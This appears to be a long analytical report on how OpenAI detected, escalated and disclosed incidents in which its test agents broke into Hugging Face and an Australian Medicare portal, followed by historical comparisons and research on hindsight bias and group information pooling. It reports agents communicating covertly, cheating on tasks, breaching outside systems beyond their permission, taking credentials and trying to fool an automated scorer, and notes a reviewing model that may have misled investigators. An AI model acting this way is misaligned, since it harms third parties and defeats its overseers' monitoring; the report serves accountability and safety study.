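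According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at the time of the first board or of the significance of the agents' communication. When the technical report came out, WIRED reported that some employees had known about the board but had apparently not told the executives in charge of security. Asked why, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier, and added that the company was still working on coordination. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already written on X that his side had not known about the agents' covert communication at that point, and that investigators' theory that day was very different from what they now know.

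The board mattered because anyone who knew about it, and knew that it went back to May, would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would make another. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to start tens of thousands more of them on the same test, so repairing the weakness they had used might not be enough. During the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet, OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the damage. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but it could not remove what the model had learned.

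It is less certain that the leaders would have stopped the test if someone had told them. The on-call staff in June knew about the board and let the test continue, much as the haulier's depot manager at Hixon would have ignored the crossing notice. But the leaders in July also knew of an administrator-level break-in at the package service, and the two facts together were more alarming than either alone.

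### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI received no alert. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone that week, the company might have taken longer to find out what they were doing.

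On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which OpenAI had approached three days earlier only as a worried customer. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators knew that an intruder had taken them. They had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the culprit within a day of comparing it.

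Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told a *New York Times* conference that he learned how serious the episode was from a message by a member of the security team, who had never seen anything like it (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026).

OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, but the earlier events came out more slowly. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the company first revealed that its agents had been exchanging messages for months. Fortune (2026) noted that it did so in a talk rather than in the written report that usually follows a security incident. The May sightings and the June decision became public three weeks later.

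### Misbehaving models or a poor response

OpenAI's explanation concentrates on the models. Its summary of the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies four patterns: the agents cheated on their tasks, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated through unapproved channels, and adopted goals from one another. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The technical report describes the outcome as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

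Several security specialists thought the response was the bigger failure. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS collected reactions from experts it works with. One of them, Jake Williams, argued that OpenAI's security team knew the agents were attacking the package service and should have watched it much more closely afterwards. He called the omission "nothing short of negligence". Another, Jessica Hebenstreit, welcomed the technical report but thought its details made OpenAI look worse.

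The two accounts are compatible. Training and impossible tasks can explain why the agents tried to get out, and a poor response can explain why OpenAI let them keep trying for six weeks. But OpenAI's word "unexpected" is hard to accept, because by the time the tests restarted on 7 July, its staff had separately seen agents on the internet without permission, a message board, and a break-in that gave agents control of an internal service.

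Williams's criticism also needs some qualification. When the responders restored the service on 5 and 6 July, they also removed shared credentials and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. These measures failed partly because the agents found another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. His criticism of the monitoring is stronger, because OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on the restarted tests after such a break-in and did not.

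OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for the review. It still makes the decision to leave these tests unmonitored look worse.

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ in how much fault they admit. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary says that they "should have" done so, and accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The summary's wording is an admission that OpenAI failed to do something it ought to have done, not just that an earlier response was possible.

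Some of this is excusable, because the warning signs are clearer in hindsight. In May, one team at a company that runs enormous numbers of agents saw an agent leaving messages, and researchers often see models cheat on tests. Few people would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from that. But, as with the FBI's questions about the *Cole* suspects, nobody had to predict the attack to act on forbidden internet access.

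OpenAI also had trouble classifying the intrusion. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood it primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of what researchers call *misalignment*, in which models pursue their tasks in ways their developers did not want. A security team looks for the way in and closes it, while alignment researchers would want to know why the agents were trying to get in and whether they would try again. As with GM's stalling cars, the classification determined which specialists looked at the problem, and on 5 July it went to security staff.

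The technical report is much less informative about people than about software. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it includes none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Readers can learn why the agents needed a missing file on 12 May, but not why the on-call staff left the test running on 27 June.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. He also accuses the company of misleading the public. Altman rejected Bonta's description, although Infobae quotes him as calling the incident a complete mistake. He and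 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that a company can make AI safe only by exposing it to real conditions in stages. That argument is reasonable for products, but it is weak here because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the intrusion and had intended the tests to be isolated from the outside world.

### Six days on site

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as the company's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board, and that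 about 700 of them had joined the attack.

They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had got their test answers. Press accounts had suggested that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding one another.

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sightings in May. The official dates included the June alert and the July restart, but the investigators could not examine those decisions because none of the seven questions they had agreed to answer was about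 a member of staff. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had encouraged them.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. This left several human decisions without any outside examination:

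- what the team in May did about the agents it had seen
- why the on-call staff let the test continue in June
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person knew
- why OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests

The investigators did not see the company's report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so OpenAI is still the only source for nearly everything in the table above.

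Critics thought the terms too generous to OpenAI. The company chose the dates, could remove any non-public information, and commented on the draft, after which the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone. It also decides whether to give the same investigators access next time. Some readers concluded that the work should not be called independent. Shortly after the intrusion, METR itself had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. Its list of questions for such an investigation included how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agreement excluded both questions, so the investigators did not look at other episodes, such as the breach of a Medicare portal.

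The method also had weaknesses. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Sol had played a small part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

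There is a good case for accepting the terms anyway. The agreement dates from 29 July, so the public had an outside account within a month. OpenAI planned for a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and about $400,000 of free computing. They took no fee. They were allowed to say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe, and they said it had not. The investigators knew agents' behaviour best, and they might have learned little about management in six days. They called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

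It was a good precedent for studying agents, but a poor one for finding out what an institution knew. Anton Valukas was less independent of GM than these three were of OpenAI, but he could ask more than 230 people when they had learned about the ignition switch. Wijk and colleagues spoke at length to nine researchers about agents. This narrow scope would do no harm if another investigation covered the rest, but in August OpenAI was still reviewing its own handling of the early signals and had not commissioned anyone outside to do so.

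### What OpenAI promised to change

The technical report sets out a long list of security measures. The ones that affect escalation are:

- written triggers, graded by severity, for when staff must escalate a model's behaviour
- a clearer list of the teams that must take part in the response
- clear authority to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart
- monitors that notify safety and security staff, with a target of 30 minutes, and page them at any hour in the most serious cases
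- an expectation that those staff will pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false
- tools to stop every test of a given kind across the company

The triggers would cover attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents, which the team saw in May and the responders saw in June. The rule was written afterwards, so that match is unsurprising, but it is harder to know whether the triggers will fit the next incident.

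The rule about pausing is the most important change because it moves the burden of proof. In June a test continued because nobody on call saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a test that sets off a severe alert should stop unless staff can show the alert is mistaken. Robert Allinson thought NASA should have treated the launch of *Challenger* the same way. But OpenAI only "expects" responders to pause, and it was still building the equipment to stop a test automatically if nobody replied.

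According to OpenAI, some of this was in force by late August. The company required monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and it had connected the monitors to automatic alerts. The written rules for escalation were less advanced. The technical report lists them under "Changes made" but describes what the protocol "will" do.

Since then, there has been more evidence of effort than of results. Altman said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, in what he called its first security sprint. That would be a large commitment, but it does not show that a worried researcher can now reach someone with the authority to stop a test.

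A dispute in October raised doubts about how safe staff would feel speaking up. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety team members involved in investigating the intrusion. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. This does not establish that the company punished anyone for raising a concern. But a team like the one in May would have to consider their jobs when deciding whether to speak up, which the monitors would not.

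On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside assessors that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's work could give the first outside evidence on whether the new monitors work. None of the four has announced plans to study how staff escalate what they notice.

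The terms are better than those of the summer in some ways. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, still thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to match a rival's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way, a restriction that would matter a great deal to anyone trying to establish who told whom about the message board. Apollo may tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

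## OpenAI and the late notice of the Medicare portal breach

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations whose systems its agents had entered. By 12 August 2026 its security team had recorded that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. One team therefore had the essential fact, whereas before the Hugging Face intrusion different people at OpenAI had seen separate warning signs and nobody had put them together. The company still took four weeks to tell the agency that ran the website, and the Prime Minister's office did not find out for another nine days.

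### The access in June

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use its online portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up totals for health spending and subsidised medicines. In June OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked some of the safeguards in its products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published figures.

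Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to the Medicare portal and found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server.

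The damage seems to have been small. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, an Associated Press story.

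The agent got in on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, a nearly identical story, mistakenly gives the date as 18 July, which would put the breach after the Hugging Face intrusion and make OpenAI's notice look a month quicker than it was.

### From a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office

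On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's timeline of those documents. Information about the report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre comes from *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* in Tom's Hardware, and the last two dates come from the Associated Press story.

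| Date in Australia | Who had the information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | Nobody at OpenAI or in the government | The agent entered the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | The team recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI's security team | The team e-mailed an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | Staff found the e-mail in a daily check |
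| 14 September | The agency's technology executives | Staff began testing whether the flaw was real |
| 15 September | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | Services Australia confirmed the flaw and reported it |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | They heard of the incident for the first time |
| 22 September | Government officials | OpenAI gave them a technical briefing |
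| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach |

Just under 83 days passed between the access and the e-mail. The widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the e-mail. For the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports a spokesperson saying that the company took three months to notify the government because it was unaware of the breach. That explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the remaining 29.

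The e-mail sat unread in a government inbox for about 35 hours. Gallagher admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They found the message on a Friday afternoon and began testing its claims the following Monday. Albanese called OpenAI's use of a generic address unacceptable, with some justification, but the information also moved slowly after staff had found the e-mail. The cyber security centre knew by 15 September, while the AI Safety Institute, which exists to deal with risks from AI, apparently heard four days later.

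Both institutions at first treated the matter as a website flaw. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in its e-mail, and Services Australia's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, told the agency's other technology executives about a "potential vulnerability". These descriptions were accurate but omitted the more alarming fact that an AI agent had already used the flaw without being asked to. OpenAI did mention in the e-mail that one of its models had found the way in and read files. But the e-mail arrived among tip-offs from the public, where the first job is to check whether the flaw exists, which doesn't require consulting the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had classified the July break-in at its package service in much the same way.

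### Kwon's explanations

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Sam Altman declined to attend, so the committee could not ask him when he first heard about the breach.

Committee members asked Kwon why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, he replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He did not identify these people in his answer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also gave a different reason for the delay, which was that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that neither reason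 was good enough.

The technical explanation is believable. Security researchers who find a flaw normally report it privately to the owner's security staff, and Services Australia kept its inbox for that purpose. But those researchers are usually outsiders offering help, whereas OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done to the agency's server. McDonald was also a technical counterpart, and the company could have telephoned him. The explanation also doesn't account for the four weeks, because the owner needs to hear about a flaw quickly in order to repair it. This one was still there on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and anyone else who found it in that time might have used it.

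*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company delayed notice because it wanted to give the government a full account. But the e-mail it sent after four weeks was not a full account, and one of its assurances seems to have been wrong. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's public statement less than three weeks later, which IT-Online reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This is one of the most urgent details for a security team, because an intruder may be able to use stolen credentials to get back in.

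OpenAI may simply have learned more in those weeks. In that case its inquiry was still incomplete when it wrote to Services Australia, and it could have written in August with much the same caveats. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's briefing on 22 September. OpenAI had compared evidence with Hugging Face in July, so by August it knew how much an affected organisation could add to an inquiry.

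On 26 August, OpenAI admitted to weaknesses in escalation before the Hugging Face intrusion. By then its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, and Services Australia would not hear of it for another two.

None of this suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the breach for good. Kwon agreed with a committee member that Australia might never have discovered it without the e-mail, so OpenAI could probably have kept it hidden by saying nothing. There was also a reasonable case for not telling the public in September. On the 16th OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, with six examples that did not include this breach. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only on the 15th, and an announcement might have led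 other people to it. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But these reasons apply only to telling the public, not to telling Services Australia, which needed the information to fix the flaw.

### Early notice and false alarms

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was better to tell people early, even when it had only partial information. This is probably right, but the case for waiting deserves more attention than he gave it.

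OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A search that large will turn up a great many events that look like break-ins and are not. The company's statement described activity at three other Australian bodies besides Services Australia, and these cases show how hard it can be to tell:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that hands out credentials to any browser. It sent requests that returned the system's settings and logs.
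- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded figures that appear to have been public. Their attempts to get past its access controls failed.

OpenAI decided that the last case did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". In the Victorian case, OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, since that depended on the agency's policies. Someone at the agency might have answered that question in an afternoon, but OpenAI could not have settled it through further internal study.

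As a rough model, suppose that a false alarm does an agency *F* units of harm in wasted work, that hearing about a real breach a month late does it *D* units of harm, and that *p* is the probability that the breach is real. Waiting a month is worse on average than giving notice now when *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*). If a month's delay does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a company should give notice once it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the breach is real.

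The Medicare portal was a clear case. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so *p* was close to one, and only the extent of the access remained uncertain. A false alarm would have taken up a few days of Services Australia's time, judging by how long its staff took to confirm the flaw.

This calculation is less clear-cut when applied to many notices, because false alarms make people pay less attention to later ones. For example, Services Australia's inbox received hoaxes and staff checked it once a day, so a real warning waited with everything else. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If AI developers reported every suspicious run, agencies might come to treat their messages like anonymous tip-offs. That risk is a good reason to set a reporting threshold and state how certain each notice is, but not to delay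 reporting a breach that the company has already confirmed.

Early notices will also contain more mistakes. An agency can cope with a mistake if the sender said the point was uncertain, but a false reassurance may lead it to skip a precaution. In mid-August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia that it did not yet know whether the agent had taken credentials. That would have helped the agency more than being told in September that OpenAI had found no evidence of this.

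### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised both for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). At the hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it did not fully understand what had happened, and would work out the rest with them. He also promised regular updates.

Other changes should make such incidents rarer or easier to detect. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there use stored copies of web pages. It believes its current monitors would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff to review it urgently. The company is also reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from tests run since November 2025, and says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its own models examine it. It offered the Australian agencies technical support and,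 according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), planned an Australian task force with independent experts to improve coordination between AI developers and governments.

Kwon's best evidence of improvement was a more recent hack, which he said OpenAI had reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. He credited monitoring that now runs during tests and raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Two days is much better than 83, but the comparison overstates the effect of the new notification policy. OpenAI took 54 of the 83 days to notice anything, and better monitoring would have shortened that period whatever the policy was. His reported answer also leaves open whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery. The case is also bad news, because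 OpenAI was telling another Australian government about a hack in the same week that it apologised for the earlier ones.

The new promise has not yet been tested in a difficult case. A live alarm gives staff one recent event to report, but the search through old records turns up many ambiguous ones. OpenAI's staff were dealing with results from that search when they decided to wait in August.

### Anthropic's record

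Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave evidence on the same day. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said that if it had found any, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

Anthropic's own history makes that claim hard to take on trust. In July it revealed that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it has not named. The Turkish news service Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), dated the tests back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach. Anthropic may, however, have told the organisations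 well before it told the public. Orr could be right about his company's practice, but an outsider can't check without knowing who the organisations were and when they were told.

### The Australian review and the planned law

Albanese's government set up a taskforce under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to consider whether existing procedures suit incidents caused by AI. Its members include Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute, between which notice of the breach was delayed in September. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, is helping with a separate forensic investigation. The government has also promised to examine why its security agencies did not notice the breach. It closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

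It is uncertain whether anyone will face charges. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Marles says the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone broke the law. On the day of the hearing, the government was still considering that question. An offence that requires a person to intend the access would be hard to prove, because by OpenAI's account nobody told the agent to break in and nobody knew it had until August. People did decide to wait before telling Services Australia, but the government's interest in a reporting law suggests that existing law did not clearly require them to report at all.

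By 1 December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027, and Information Age reported that the breach had strengthened the case for it. Ministers had also been considering mandatory reporting of cyber security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome. Kwon thought it would set clear expectations, since OpenAI had been making up its own standard. A reporting law would have changed what happened in August only if it specified how much a company must know before the reporting period begins. Otherwise, OpenAI's security team could have given the same reason for waiting, that it did not yet have all the facts.

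## Whether divided information is what causes the failures

Every failure described so far involved divided information, and the people who lacked a vital fact usually said afterwards that nobody had told them.

| Case | Was the partition intended? | Separate fragments | Who could have joined them | What those without them said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hixon | No | Slow, long load; 24-second warning | Ministry or haulier | A haulier's director: had not thought of a vehicle crossing slowly |
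| Oak Ridge | Yes | Uranium in solution; the effect of water | Segrè and Feynman, who did | Astonished, but heard in time |
| September 2001 | Partly | Al-Mihdhar's visa; the *Cole* inquiry | CIA and FBI analysts | New York agents: had asked and got no answer |
| *Challenger* | No | Engineers' objections; the final launch decision | Mulloy or Reinartz | Aldrich and Moore: never heard the objections |
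| *Columbia* | No | Need for pictures; power to request them | Ham | Ham: could find nobody who required pictures |
| General Motors | Not at first | Stalls; airbag failures; the altered switch | Engineers or lawyers | GM's inquiry: top executives uninformed |
| Post Office | Partly | Horizon's bugs; the prosecutions | Fujitsu's experts, company lawyers | Vennells: colleagues had not passed on what she needed |
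| Bank of New England | No | Withdrawals; the duty to report | A head teller | The bank: poor communication is not a crime |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | No | Open doors; the decision to sail | Bosun or chief officer | The captain: assumed the doors were shut |
| Hugging Face | No | Message board; break-in; training records | OpenAI's responders | Security chief: did not know the agents were communicating |
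| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI's record of the breach; the agency's control of the portal | OpenAI's security team | Albanese: a public inbox was unacceptable |

The fragments were mostly routine information, and the people who held them had good reason to hold them. The person best placed to connect them was usually in the middle of the institution, such as an analyst, a project manager or a lawyer. Whether the information was divided on purpose mattered less than one might expect. Oak Ridge had the strictest secrecy, yet the warning arrived in time, partly because an identifiable officer could lift the secrecy rule.

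The cases differ most in whether the information reached the people who needed it. Steve Bongardt never got the file on al-Mihdhar, and the jury that convicted Seema Misra never heard about the Horizon bug. But Marshall's managers listened to Thiokol's engineers argue against launching *Challenger*, GM's review committee discussed the stalling cars, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced its agents to their message board. These people had a warning and misjudged it, so they would have learned little from a better channel. *Challenger* belongs in both groups, because Arnold Aldrich never heard about the engineers' objections.

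An inquiry into any large institution will find divided information, so finding it after a disaster does not prove that it caused the disaster. Better evidence comes from comparing what people could see beforehand with what seemed obvious later, and from comparing groups and organisations that handle divided knowledge differently.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States. She distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger amount that pointed elsewhere or was irrelevant. American officials had plenty of signals but could not pick them out. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, in a passage that Fischhoff (2003) quotes in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

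Her argument is a problem for anyone who blames divided information, because combining reports also combines their noise. An analyst with 1,000 reports has 499,500 possible pairs to compare, and nothing shows beforehand which pair matters.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first published his paper in 1975. He recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the research. In his first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on a real but unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. For some students, the passage did not include the outcome. For the rest, Fischhoff added a sentence saying that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, whether or not it really had. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

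Students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. Telling people an outcome raised their estimate of its probability in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of seven, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Investigators who read old memos after a disaster also know the outcome, and this may affect which memos seem relevant to them.

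Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who did not know it, and the error was 8.7 points. Edward Gibbens deserves credit for trying to judge everyone at Hixon from their position at the time, but these results suggest that such efforts remove only a little of the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct earlier perspectives might reduce it.

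The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. The successful study tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparison and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their data. Researchers have nevertheless found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court judgments.

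Even if hindsight bias were as strong as Fischhoff first found, it would not explain away these cases. He calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If an inquiry thinks a disaster had a 60% chance of happening, halving the odds lowers this to about 43%, which would still have been alarming. The correction is rough because Fischhoff's students were reading short passages about unfamiliar events.

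Documents written before the outcome are better protection against hindsight bias. Boisjoly warned of losing a flight six months before *Challenger*, Anne Chambers described a recurring Horizon fault in 2006, and a Wisconsin state trooper connected GM's ignition switch with its airbags in 2007. Investigators chose these documents with hindsight, but the people who wrote them did not have it. The bias is a more serious problem for claims that someone should have connected two facts when neither fact worried the person who held it. Such claims include those about the officials at Hixon before the near miss at Leominster and about the first names the NSA had from an intercept.

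### Experiments that divide information on purpose

Laboratory experiments can show whether dividing information changes a decision, because researchers can give every member of some groups all the facts and split the same facts among the members of other groups. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, some good, some bad and the rest neutral. Candidate A was the best, with eight good attributes and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

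In some groups everyone read everything. In others, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, with a different two for each member. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together the members still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because members can see the best choice only by combining what they know.

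Of the 18 groups whose members all had the full information, 83% chose A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did so. Discussion did not correct first impressions and sometimes strengthened them. In the version that favoured B, 61% of the students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. The seven divided groups that chose A all happened to include at least two people who had preferred him before the discussion.

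Stasser and Titus thought that discussion favours facts that everyone already has. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which keeps unwelcome facts out of the discussion. Stasser and Titus had expected groups that started out split between B and C to exchange more information and find A more often, but these groups did no better.

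Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when their information was divided. Larger groups talked for longer and covered more of the shared information, but they did not necessarily discuss more of what only one member knew or make better decisions.

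Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found more direct evidence that pooling matters. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

These studies are the best evidence that divided information can cause bad decisions, because chance determined who received which facts. They also show that people may fail to pool what they know even when they are in the same room, free to talk, and have no boss. Later experiments suggest that even if groups exchanged every fact, almost half would still miss the best choice, because people judge new facts in light of a preference they have already formed. Marshall's managers judged Boisjoly's evidence about the soot in much the same way.

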